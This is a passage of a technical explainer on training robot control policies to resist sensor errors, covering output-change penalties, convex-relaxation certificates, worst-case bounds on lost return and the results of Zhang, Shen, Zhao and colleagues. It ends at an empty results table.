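Take a small network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is $3a - 2b$. At a reading of $x = 1$, the hidden units are 1 and 0, and the output is 3. If the reading can be wrong by 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

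- The input lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
- The first hidden unit therefore lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
- Before the ReLU, the second unit lies between $-0.1$ and 0.1, and after it between 0 and 0.1.
- The output is at least $3 \times 0.9 - 2 \times 0.1 = 2.5$ and at most $3 \times 1.1 - 2 \times 0 = 3.3$.

The output can therefore change by at most 0.5. The largest change is actually 0.3. Below $x = 1$ the output is $3x$, which falls to 2.7 at $x = 0.9$, and above $x = 1$ it is $x + 2$, which rises only to 3.1 at $x = 1.1$. The interval calculation overestimates the change because its lower limit of 2.5 uses $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ at the same time, but the first needs a reading of 0.9 and the second needs a reading of 1.1.

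Gradient search can err in the opposite direction on this network, by underestimating the change. From a random start below 1, it moves down to 0.9 and finds the true change of 0.3. From a start above 1, it moves up to 1.1 and stops there, with a change of only 0.1. The true squared penalty is 0.09, but the methods can give 0.01, 0.09 or 0.25, depending on which one is used and where gradient search starts.

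Tighter relaxations keep the output as an expression in the input error for longer, so that terms can cancel. For errors $\delta$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the second unit never exceeds the straight line $(\delta + 0.1)/2$, which passes above the kink in the ReLU. The output is therefore at least $3(1+\delta) - (\delta + 0.1) = 2.9 + 2\delta$, which is never below 2.7. The straight line removes the overestimate completely in this example, but in a deep network some of it remains and usually grows from layer to layer.

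*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* describes a method that derives such lines automatically for general network structures, much as deep-learning software derives gradients. Zhang and colleagues use its software, auto_LiRPA. The method also accepts perturbation sets other than balls and boxes. Its output is a formula in the network's weights, so training can lower the upper limit by ordinary gradient descent.

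If training lowers the upper limit at a state, the true worst case cannot exceed the new limit. Gradient search doesn't guarantee this, since the policy may still respond sharply to an error that the search missed. But a loose limit also penalizes action changes that cannot happen. In the small network, the penalty would be 0.25 instead of 0.09, so training would flatten the policy more than its real sensitivity requires.

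### Certificates for the finished policy

After training, the same calculation can certify a policy by giving an upper bound, at a given state, on how much any error in the set can change the output. Zhang and colleagues report these bounds, averaged over 50 episodes, for policies whose motor commands run from $-1$ to 1. For the hopper policy trained with the penalty, the command to a motor could vary over a range of at most 0.025 on average. For an ordinary policy, the limit was 1.448 out of a possible 2, which is almost no guarantee.

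The two figures are upper limits, so they do not show that the ordinary policy is 58 times as sensitive. Training with a relaxation makes a network easy to bound as well as steady, while an ordinary network is hard to bound. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter relaxation for the ordinary policies than for the penalized ones, so they did not bias the comparison against the ordinary policies, but the ordinary policy's true sensitivity still lies somewhere below its limit.

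For Gaussian policies, the certificates give an upper bound on the KL divergence. On the hopper, the bound was 0.12 with the penalty and 32 without it. By the equal-width formula, these correspond to shifts of the curve's centre by about 0.5 and 8 standard deviations. On the humanoid, the penalty lowered the bound from 925,140 to 3.5, which still allows a shift of about 2.7 standard deviations, enough to make the robot's commands mostly different from the intended ones.

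A certificate on the action does not certify the return, because that would also require tracing the effects of the changed action through the robot's physics. The certificate can also be loose even when the policy works well. On a pole-balancing task, the certified range was 0.787 for the penalized policy and 0.992 for the ordinary one, yet the penalized policy kept a perfect score under all five attacks Zhang and colleagues tried.

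Video games with a fixed list of moves allow a stronger guarantee. If no error in the set can change the chosen move in any frame, the score cannot change either. Zhang and colleagues obtained this guarantee for a Pong policy trained by convex relaxation, but only for the starting positions they tested. If some frames cannot be certified, checking the score means following every combination of possible moves in those frames. Twenty such frames with two possible moves each give over a million episodes. Training by gradient search also produced a Pong policy with a perfect score under attack, but the relaxation could not certify any of its moves. That policy may be just as steady, or it may fail under an error that the attack did not find.

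### What each method costs

An ordinary update needs one forward pass through the network, from input to output, and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each step of gradient search adds another forward and backward pass, and the penalty adds one more of each for the disturbed input. An update with one search step therefore takes about three times as much network computation as an ordinary update, and an update with ten search steps takes about twelve times as much.

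| Method | Result compared with the true maximum | Cost of finding it | Published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | At or below | One forward and one backward pass per step | Shen and colleagues: 10 steps of $0.2\epsilon$. Zhao and colleagues: 1 or 3 steps |
| Langevin dynamics | At or below | The same | Zhang and colleagues: 10 steps of $\epsilon/10$, or 5 of $\epsilon/5$ |
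| Interval bounds alone | At or above, often far above | About two forward passes | Zhang and colleagues avoided these because others had found training unstable |
| Interval bounds with a tighter backward calculation | At or above, closer | A few forward passes | Zhang and colleagues' choice |

The tightest relaxations can take orders of magnitude longer than a forward pass, so they suit checking a finished policy better than training one.

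If simulating the robot takes most of the training time, the total rises by less than these figures imply. Zhang and colleagues report that simulation does take most of the time for their simulated robots, whose policy networks are small. For video-game policies, which read images through larger networks, training on one graphics card took about 15 hours without a penalty, 40 with a search and 50 with convex relaxation. Zhao and colleagues' policy update involves no simulation, so network passes take up most of its computing time. For the simplest arm, 300 passes over 1.5 million states require 450 million searches, so it helps to keep each one short.

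### Differentiating through the search

The weight update in step 7 treats the error as a constant, but the error depends on the weights, because the search used them to find it. Zhao and colleagues offer a second version of their method that accounts for this. It comes from *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021), a paper on language tasks. In a Stackelberg game, an economic model, a leader moves first and knows how the follower will respond. Here the weight update is the leader and the search is the follower.

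Let $W$ be the weights, $Q$ the imitation loss, $r$ the squared output change, and $\delta_K$ the error after $K$ steps. At one state, the Stackelberg gradient is

$$\frac{dQ}{dW} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial W} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial \delta_K}\,\frac{d\delta_K}{dW}.$$

The ordinary method uses only the first two terms. The third multiplies the effect of the error on the output change by the effect of the weights on the error. To compute it, the software follows the search from the beginning. If $\Delta$ is the move that a single search step makes, then

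$$\frac{d\delta_k}{dW} = \frac{d\delta_{k-1}}{dW} + \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial W} + \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \delta_{k-1}}\,\frac{d\delta_{k-1}}{dW},$$

starting from zero, since the random draw does not depend on the weights. The move $\Delta$ already contains a gradient, so this requires second derivatives. Zhao and colleagues call $d\delta_K/dW$ the most expensive term to compute.

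Their reason for the extra term is that the ordinary scheme gives neither player an advantage, so the search may produce errors that are too strong and make the policy generalise badly. Danskin's 1967 theorem is a good test of this argument. It concerns the maximum of a function over a fixed set, such as the largest output change over the perturbation set. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) gives the relevant case, in which only one error attains the maximum. The gradient of the maximum with respect to the weights is then the ordinary gradient with that error held fixed, so the third term is zero.

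The third term is zero when the search finds the exact worst error. If that error lies inside the ball, the gradient with respect to $\delta$ is zero there, because otherwise a nearby error would be worse. If it lies on the surface, the gradient points straight outwards, while a small change in the weights can only move the worst error along the surface, at a right angle to the gradient. The product of the gradient and this movement is zero in both cases. The ordinary update therefore already accounts fully for how the worst error will respond, and any gain from the third term has to come from the search being inexact.

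The table shows the term's effect in that case for the linear policy. It gives the gradient of the penalty with respect to each gain, in units of $\epsilon^2$, after full-length steps from the diagonal start. An exact search gives gradients of 6 and 0, because only the larger gain affects the worst case.

| Search | Gain of 3, ordinary | Gain of 3, Stackelberg | Gain of 1, ordinary | Gain of 1, Stackelberg |
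|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 5.93 | 6.06 | 0.02 | −0.36 |
| Two steps | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.0003 | −0.009 |
| Exact | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods are about equally accurate for the larger gain. For the smaller gain, the Stackelberg gradient after one step is negative, so gradient descent would raise that gain. This would leave the true worst case at 0.300 and lower the measured penalty only because the single step would end further from the steep direction. The extra term can therefore push training toward weights that make the search less effective, and it shrinks as the search improves.

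The Stackelberg version is not necessarily harmful for real networks, since a weaker error may help a policy that the ordinary penalty flattens too much. But for the same network weights and random start, both versions run the same search and find the same error, and a smaller error radius or penalty weight would soften the penalty more directly. Zhao and colleagues ran one search step on their robot arms, a setting where the extra term could matter, and got mixed results across their tests.

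*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Danskin's theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the ordinary method when the search is inexact, although training image classifiers this way works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the search stops far from the maximum.

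Training can also go wrong when several errors are equally bad. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Latorre and colleagues showed in 2023 that an update based on just one of these errors can raise the worst-case loss. The output-change penalty tends to create such ties. When errors are limited to a Euclidean ball, the penalty pushes down the largest gain until it meets the next one. For example, if the gains on two inputs are both 1, an update based on an error in the first input lowers only the first gain, and the worst case stays the same until a later search picks the second input. Random starts make it likely that successive updates cover both.

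### The same search as an attack

The search used in training can also test the trained policy. Zhang and colleagues call this test the maximal action difference attack. At every time step, the attacker starts from the robot's true state, searches the perturbation set for the reading that changes the action most, and passes it to the policy. The robot then moves from its true state. For a Gaussian policy, the search measures the change by the KL divergence, as the penalty does. The attacker needs the policy's weights but no critic or knowledge of the reward, whereas attacks that aim to lower the return need an estimate of how good each action is.

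Shen and colleagues test their policies this way, with the same ten steps as in training. This is a weak check, because a policy can look steady if both searches miss the same error. More steps, new random starts or a certificate make the check stronger. Zhang and colleagues attacked their most robust video-game policies with a related gradient search, and the scores were no lower with 50 steps than with 10.

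## Why would steadier actions protect the robot's performance?

An engineer wants a robot to keep its return when its sensors are wrong, but the output-change penalty limits only how far an input error can move the robot's actions. Two theoretical arguments connect action changes to lost return. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss by the change in the policy's action distribution, whatever the robot's physics. Zhao and colleagues assume that the physics responds smoothly and bound the loss using the policy's Lipschitz constant. Both arguments are sound after small corrections, but they limit only the harm that an error can do. A robot that needs constant adjustment to stay upright can still do worse with a steadier policy.

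### An adversary that alters only the reading

Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with an added perturbation set $B(s)$, which contains the readings the policy may receive when the true state is $s$. An adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks one of these readings for each state. The policy draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, but the robot moves from its true state $s$.

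The partially observable Markov decision process, an older model of imperfect sensors, gives every reading a fixed probability, which suits ordinary noise. In the adversarial version, the reading is whichever one most reduces the policy's performance, so it changes when the policy changes.

If the policy is fixed, finding the worst adversary means solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The adversary's actions are the readings in $B(s)$, and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. A worst adversary therefore exists, and it does not need to randomise. Zhang and colleagues consider only memoryless adversaries, but standard theory implies that memory would not help an adversary against a fixed memoryless policy.

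The return that the policy collects from state $s$ under its worst adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

A computer can solve this by repeated sweeps over a table of values, one for each state. In each state, it tries every allowed reading, works out the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and keeps the lowest result. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$. At a discount of 0.99, about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce the error to a hundredth of what it was. This works only when the states are few enough to list, so it can't be used for a real arm or walker.

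### A problem with no best policy

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Zhang and colleagues show this with three states arranged in a circle and two actions, "stay" and "move on". In state 1, moving on earns a reward of 1. In states 2 and 3, staying earns 1. Everything else earns nothing, the discount is 0.99, and the adversary can report any state as any other. (The paper's printed list of transitions does not match its results, but these rules do.)

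Without an adversary, the best policy moves on in state 1 and stays in the other two. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a value of 100 from any starting state. The adversary can reduce this value to zero by reporting state 2 when the robot is in state 1, so the policy stays, and state 1 when the robot is in state 2 or 3, so the policy moves on.

An adversary that changes the reading cannot affect a policy that ignores it. The table shows returns under the worst adversary. The row for staying 90% of the time is an added calculation.

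| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move on with equal chance | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay 90% of the time | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Eight policies always choose the same action at the same reading. Six of them use both actions, and the adversary can hold all six to zero. The other two each use only one action, and each does worse than the coin flip from at least one start. In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, some non-random policy always does at least as well as a random one.

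No policy is best from every state. Always staying earns 100 from states 2 and 3, the most possible, so a policy that was best everywhere would have to earn 100 there too. To do that, it would have to stay with certainty at every reading, because otherwise the adversary would report a reading at which it sometimes moves on. But always staying earns nothing from state 1, where flipping a coin between staying and moving on earns 50.

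Part of the difficulty is requiring one policy to be best from every starting state. If the robot always starts in state 1, staying 90% of the time is better than a coin flip. If it is equally likely to start in each state, always staying does even better, averaging 66.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the definition of optimality or allowing policies that use their history. In this example, a policy with memory could solve the problem if it also received its reward. It could stay once and, if it earned nothing, conclude it was in state 1 and move on. It would then earn 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others, whatever the adversary reported.

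The bottom four policies in the table never respond to their reading, so their output-change penalty is zero, yet their returns range from 0 to 100. A low penalty means that the adversary can reduce a policy's return only slightly, but that return may be small even without the adversary.

### How much return can a changed action cost?

Since a best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's return with correct readings, $V(s)$, and its worst-case return. They measure the change in the policy's actions by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. If a correct reading gives two moves probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and a wrong reading gives 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is 0.1. With $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward for one step, their theorem is

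$$\max_s \big\{V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big\} \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\; \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

The constant is slightly too small. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that the 2020 proof dropped from one of its two terms. The corrected constant is

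$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant rises from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward, which makes no practical difference. At 0.5, it rises by a third, from 6 to 8 times the largest reward.

A simple argument shows where the corrected constant comes from. Imagine the same robot running twice, once with correct readings and once with the adversary's. If the total variation is $\tau$ in every state, the random draws in the two runs can be matched so that both choose the same action with probability $1-\tau$ at each step, until they first differ. They first differ at step $t$ with probability $\tau(1-\tau)^t$. From then on, the second run can lose at most $2R_{\max}$ per step, which is worth $2\gamma^t R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Adding up over all steps gives

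$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\tau}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1 - \gamma(1-\tau)\big)},$$

which is always below the corrected bound and very close to it when $\tau$ is small. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the adversary has many steps in which to cause a wrong action, and the other because the consequences can last for many steps.

Some robots would lose exactly this much. Suppose a robot earns $R_{\max}$ per step on a narrow ledge, and one wrong action drops it into a pit where it earns $-R_{\max}$ per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, it loses $0.079 R_{\max}$. This exceeds the 2020 formula's limit of $0.060 R_{\max}$, so that formula is false here, but it is within the corrected limit of $0.080 R_{\max}$. The example also shows that no general theorem can give a much tighter bound for small changes without assumptions about the physics. Most robots can recover from a slightly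 wrong torque, so the bound is far too pessimistic for them.

Andam and colleagues also replace the largest total variation over all states with an average over the states that the policy visits when its readings are correct, with later visits discounted. The averaging matches what training does. The average can leave out the states the adversary drives the robot into because, in the argument with two runs, the bound already assumes the largest possible loss from the moment the runs first differ, and until then the robot is in its normal states.

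Averaging can make a large difference. Suppose that the total variation is 0.001 in 99% of the visited states and 0.5 in the rest. At a discount of 0.99, the limit based on the maximum is $10{,}000 R_{\max}$, and the limit based on the average is about $120 R_{\max}$. During training, the visited states come from the previous version of the policy, so the limit based on the average needs an extra term for how much the policy has changed since then. The learning algorithm keeps that change small by restricting the size of each update.

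### When does the bound say anything?

With a discount of 0.99, a policy's return lies between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so an adversary can reduce it by at most $200R_{\max}$. The bound is $20{,}000R_{\max}$ times the total variation, so it is informative only when the total variation is below 0.01. For any discount, the threshold is $1-\gamma$.

| Discount | Corrected constant | Largest possible loss | Total variation must be below | Permitted shift of a Gaussian policy's mean |
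|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | $0.25\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | 20,000 | 200 | 0.01 | $0.025\sigma$ |
| 0.999 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.001 | $0.0025\sigma$ |

The constants and losses are in units of $R_{\max}$. The last column gives the distance that an input error may move the centre of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the centre moves by $d$ and the width stays the same, the total variation is

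$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 \;\approx\; \frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \;\approx\; 0.40\,\frac{d}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $z$.

Zhang and colleagues give a value twice as large, $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;d/\sigma \approx 0.80\,d/\sigma$, because they use two conventions for total variation. Their lemma on Gaussian distributions uses the full sum of the absolute differences in probability, which runs from 0 to 2. Their proof of the performance bound uses half that sum, which runs from 0 to 1, and this is also the convention in Andam and colleagues' work and in the table. Combining the two formulas as printed would limit the shift in the mean to $0.0125\sigma$, half of what the theorem allows. The factor of two doesn't affect training, because it only rescales the penalty's weight.

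For a motor whose commands run from $-1$ to 1, with $\sigma = 0.2$ and a discount of 0.99, the permitted shift is 0.005, or 0.25% of the motor's range. The distance $d$ combines the shifts of all the motors, so if 16 motors shift equally, each may move by only $0.006\sigma$.

The published policies are far from this range. Zhang and colleagues penalise the KL divergence because total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, and they relate the two with the inequality $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. Under this inequality, the KL divergence must be below 0.0002 to guarantee a total variation below 0.01. Their certified limit on the KL divergence for the penalised hopper averaged 0.12, which is 600 times as large. That limit corresponds to a total variation of about 0.19, and at a discount of 0.99 the bound would then allow a loss of about $3{,}900R_{\max}$. Even the sharper formula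 from the two-run argument allows a loss of $192R_{\max}$ out of a possible $200R_{\max}$. The policy's true sensitivity may be below its certified limit, but it would have to be far lower for the theorem to protect the hopper's return.

The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to choose this penalty than as a guarantee for a trained policy. It shows that the loss in return goes to zero as the change in the action distribution goes to zero, but it does not predict how much return a robot keeps at the sensitivities that training reaches.

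The bound doesn't help with policies that output a single action, because their total variation is 1 whenever the two actions differ at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the action, which makes the two distributions overlap and leads to their plain-distance penalty. They note that the noise is needed only when the policy runs, so training can leave it out, but the theorem then covers the noisy policy. Adding more noise tightens the bound by lowering the total variation for the same shift in the action, but it also makes every command less accurate.

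### An argument from smooth physics

Zhao and colleagues account for how the robot responds to a slightly wrong torque. They assume that the policy, the cost of each step and the robot's physics have finite Lipschitz constants. Their value function is a discounted total cost, so lower is better.

Their proof begins with two undisturbed robots that start a distance $D$ apart and use the same policy. Let $C_f$ be the largest factor by which one step of the closed loop can stretch a difference between states, and $C_\ell$ the largest ratio between a difference in cost and a difference in state. After $t$ steps the robots are at most $C_f^t D$ apart, and their costs at that step differ by at most $C_\ell C_f^t D$. Discounting and adding up gives the Lipschitz constant of the value function,

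$$C_J = C_\ell \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (\gamma C_f)^t = \frac{C_\ell}{1 - \gamma C_f},$$

provided that $\gamma C_f$ is below 1. (The paper prints the denominator as $1 - (\gamma C_f)^t$, but the exponent does not belong there.) At a discount of 0.99, $C_J$ is about 9 times $C_\ell$ when $C_f = 0.9$, 100 times when $C_f = 1$, and 10,000 times when $C_f = 1.01$. A slightly larger $C_f$ makes the sum infinite.

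The next step brings in the sensor error. An error of size at most $\zeta$ changes the action by at most $C_\pi \zeta$, where $C_\pi$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant. The changed action has two effects:

- It changes the cost of the current step by at most $C_\ell^u C_\pi \zeta$, where $C_\ell^u$ measures how strongly the cost depends on the action.
- It moves the next state by at most $C_f^u C_\pi \zeta$, where $C_f^u$ measures how strongly the physics responds to the action. By the first part of the proof, this costs at most $\gamma C_J C_f^u C_\pi \zeta$ in the future.

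The same can happen again at every later step, and discounting those steps multiplies the total by $1/(1-\gamma)$. The extra cost is therefore at most

$$C_\pi\,\zeta\;\frac{C_\ell^u + \gamma\, C_J\, C_f^u}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound applies to policies that output a single action without added noise, and it is small for a robot that recovers quickly from errors. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that its strong assumptions may not hold in practice. Physical contact can break them. Their trajectory cost is quadratic in the state and the torque, so it gets steeper further from the robot's goal and has a Lipschitz constant only if the state and the torque stay within limits. The penalty reduces the policy's sensitivity near the training states, whereas $C_\pi$ is a maximum over all states.

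Zhao and colleagues conclude that the bound is proportional to the policy's Lipschitz constant, $C_\pi$, and that a smoother policy is therefore more robust. This holds only if the rest of the formula stays the same, but $C_f$ describes the robot and policy together, so changing the policy changes it too. If the policy's corrections keep the robot from drifting away, weakening them lowers $C_\pi$ and raises $C_f$.

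### A steady action is not the same as a stable robot

A system with one number for its state is enough to show the effect. Suppose that a robot's deviation $x$ from its target grows by 20% per step if nothing is done, as a tilt does when a pole starts to fall. The policy reads $x$ with an error $\delta$ of at most $\epsilon$ and pushes back with gain $k$:

$$x' = 1.2x + u, \qquad u = -k(x + \delta).$$

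Substituting the action gives $x' = (1.2 - k)x - k\delta$. Each step multiplies the old deviation by $1.2 - k$ and adds a new error of up to $k\epsilon$. If $|1.2 - k|$ is below 1, the largest deviation that the errors can sustain is

$$\frac{k\,\epsilon}{1 - |1.2 - k|}.$$

In this formula, a lower gain passes less of the sensor error to the motor, but a gain below 1.2 also leaves more of the old deviation uncorrected. The output-change penalty, $k^2\epsilon^2$, measures only how much error reaches the motor. The table compares this robot with one whose deviation shrinks by 20% per step when the policy does nothing ($x' = 0.8x + u$).

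| Gain $k$ | Penalty | Worst lasting deviation if $x' = 1.2x + u$ | Worst lasting deviation if $x' = 0.8x + u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.01\epsilon^2$ | Grows without limit | $0.33\epsilon$ |
| 0.3 | $0.09\epsilon^2$ | $3\epsilon$ | $0.6\epsilon$ |
| 0.6 | $0.36\epsilon^2$ | $1.5\epsilon$ | $0.75\epsilon$ |
| 1.2 | $1.44\epsilon^2$ | $1.2\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ |
| 2 | $4\epsilon^2$ | $10\epsilon$ | Grows without limit |

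For the robot that tends to fall, the best gain is 1.2. Lowering the gain from 2 to 1.2 reduces the worst deviation from $10\epsilon$ to $1.2\epsilon$, so the penalty helps over this range. Lowering it further, to 0.3, increases the worst deviation to $3\epsilon$. Below 0.2, the robot diverges from any starting deviation, even with a perfect sensor. The penalty keeps decreasing until the gain reaches zero, where the robot is certain to fall.

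The simplest explanation for why steady actions protect a robot is probably that a lower gain reduces the effect of sensor errors. This always holds for a robot that returns to its target by itself, meaning its own growth factor is below 1. When the growth factor is above 1, lowering the gain helps only until the policy starts to lose control of the robot, and lowering it further increases the effect of sensor errors. Even where a lower gain is safer against sensor errors, it slows recovery from real disturbances. In the falling robot, a bump disappears in one step at a gain of 1.2 but takes seven steps to halve at a gain of 0.3.

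The most damaging type of error also changes with the gain. At a gain of 0.3, it is a constant sensor offset, which pushes the robot $0.3\epsilon$ off target in the first step, $0.57\epsilon$ by the second and eventually $3\epsilon$. At a gain of 2, the policy overcorrects, and the worst error changes sign at every step, making the robot swing between $10\epsilon$ and $-10\epsilon$. A constant offset at that gain would cause a lasting deviation of only $1.1\epsilon$.

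Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the right answer for this robot if $C_f$ changes with the gain. With a cost of $|x|$ per step and a discount of 0.99, the bound on the extra cost is $272\epsilon$ at a gain of 0.3, $146\epsilon$ at 0.6, $119\epsilon$ at 1.2 and $952\epsilon$ at 2. These figures are exact for a robot that starts on target, because the worst errors do add that much cost. The formula therefore gives 1.2 as the best gain, even though the policy's Lipschitz constant is four times as large there as at 0.3.

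Whether training pushes the gain too low depends on the ordinary loss. By the earlier formula for a one-input imitation policy, training lowers a gain of 0.6 in the examples to 0.2 when the penalty weight is 1 and the radius is 1.4 times the typical deviation in the examples. A skilled demonstrator keeps the deviation small, so with good examples a smaller radius is enough to lower the gain this far. Reinforcement learning gives some protection, because a robot that falls during training loses reward. Behavioural cloning doesn't run the robot during training, so its loss is only slightly higher at a gain of 0.19 than at 0.21.

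## What does the penalty do in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the penalty is an extra term in the policy's update, alongside a term that rewards the robot for doing its task. Shen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues developed this method independently in 2020. Both found that simulated robots trained with the penalty lost less return when their sensors were wrong, and some also scored higher with perfect sensors. A 2026 retest with far more attackers confirmed part of this protection, but one walker trained with the penalty lost 93% of its return.

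### Where the penalty enters the update

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) both train Gaussian policies in rounds. In each round, the robot runs its current policy for a batch of steps, and training estimates each action's advantage $A$, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. The update then tries to raise the average of $\rho A$, where $\rho$ is an action's new probability divided by its old probability, so actions with a positive advantage become more likely.

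The advantages come from the old policy, so they are reliable only if the new policy stays close to it. TRPO therefore caps the average KL divergence between the old and new action distributions. Shen and colleagues keep the cap and add the penalty to the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}\big[\rho A\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D_J\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

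where $D_J$ is the Jeffreys divergence. The cap compares two policies at the same reading, while the penalty compares one policy at two nearby readings.

PPO replaces the cap with a clip. For each action the loss is $-\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-c, 1+c)\,A)$, with $c$ typically 0.2. Once an update has made a good action 20% more likely, the loss for that action stops changing, so it no longer affects the weights. Zhang and colleagues add their KL penalty outside the clip, so it still affects the weights after the reward term stops doing so.

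Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action $\mu(s)$. It learns from a store of past steps, and its actor's ordinary loss is $-Q(s,\mu(s))$, where $Q$ is the critic. Shen and colleagues change it to

$$-Q(s,\mu(s)) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|\mu(s)-\mu(s+\delta)\|^2,$$

and Zhang and colleagues use the plain distance instead of its square. Zhang and colleagues searched weights from 0.003 to 1 for PPO, far below the 30 to 1,000 they used for DDPG on the larger robots. One likely reason is that DDPG's ordinary loss is an estimated return, which can run into the hundreds, while the actions in the penalty lie between $-1$ and 1.

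### Smoothing the critic and leaving the actor alone

Shen and colleagues also tried a version of DDPG that adds nothing to the actor's loss. It penalises the critic instead, for changing its estimate when the state changes slightly and the action stays the same:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s+\delta,a)\big)^2.$$

A small example suggests that smoothing the critic only weakly smooths the actor, even though the actor learns by following the critic. Suppose that $Q(s,a) = -(a-ks)^2$, so the best action is $ks$ and the actor ends up with gain $k$. At the best action, an input error of size $\epsilon$ changes the critic's estimate by $k^2\epsilon^2$, so the critic penalty is $k^4\epsilon^4$, while the actor penalty is $k^2\epsilon^2$. With a gain of 3 and an error of 0.1, the critic penalty is 0.0081 and the actor penalty is 0.09. With a gain of 1, they are 0.0001 and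 0.01, so the critic penalty barely restrains moderate gains.

Penalising the critic also flattens slopes that have nothing to do with steadiness. A walker that leans further forward may do worse whatever action it takes next, and an accurate critic should reflect that. Flattening this slope makes the critic less accurate without making the actor any steadier. Even so, Shen and colleagues found that the two versions behaved similarly, both in learning and under sensor errors.

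### Faster learning on small budgets

Shen and colleagues trained policies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics research. Their tasks included a snake-like swimmer, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant. For each method and task, they trained 10 policies from different random starting weights, each for 500 rounds of 1,000 steps. They kept every setting from an open-source toolkit and tuned only the penalty's radius and weight, over the wide ranges given earlier.

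With the penalty, TRPO reached a higher average return on all four tasks tested, and the 10 policies differed less from one another early in training. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the gain came mostly from the worst runs, while the best runs scored about the same with or without the penalty. On Walker and Ant, the best runs improved as well. DDPG also did better with the penalty at every percentile, especially the low ones.

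The higher curves are weaker evidence than they look. Half a million steps is a short run, and Zhang and colleagues trained for 4 to 20 times as long. A method that learns faster can lead at that point and still end up with the same performance. The comparison also gave the penalised method more attempts, since ordinary training had only one setting. If ten settings of the radius and weight were all as good as ordinary training, the best of their ten averages would still lie about 1.5 standard errors above the true value by chance. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the results are consistent across four tasks and two algorithms.

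Shen and colleagues then tested the Swimmer and HalfCheetah policies with wrong sensor readings. They drew errors at random from a box or searched for the error that changed the action most, and averaged 10 episodes per policy. Returns fell as the errors grew, but they fell more slowly for the penalised policies, whose returns also varied less under large errors. Shen and colleagues had designed the penalty to speed up learning, so they presented this robustness as a side benefit.

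### Returns under attack in 2020

Zhang and colleagues measured robustness with harder tests. They started from a PPO implementation whose settings others had tuned for three robots: Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the 376-input Humanoid. They used the same settings with and without the penalty and searched only for the penalty's weight. They trained the Hopper and Walker2d policies for 2 million steps and the Humanoid policies for 10 million.

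Each finished policy ran for 50 episodes without errors and 50 under each of five attacks. The first attack adds random noise, the second uses the critic from training, and the third searches for the largest change in action. The fourth trains its own critic to find errors that lower the return, and the fifth combines the third and fourth. The attacks could change each normalised input by up to the radius. The table gives average returns without an attack and under whichever attack lowered them most. "Langevin" means the penalty was computed by noisy gradient search, and "convex" means it was computed using an upper limit.

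| Robot (radius) | Ordinary PPO: no attack | Ordinary PPO: strongest attack | Langevin: no attack | Langevin: strongest attack | Convex: no attack | Convex: strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
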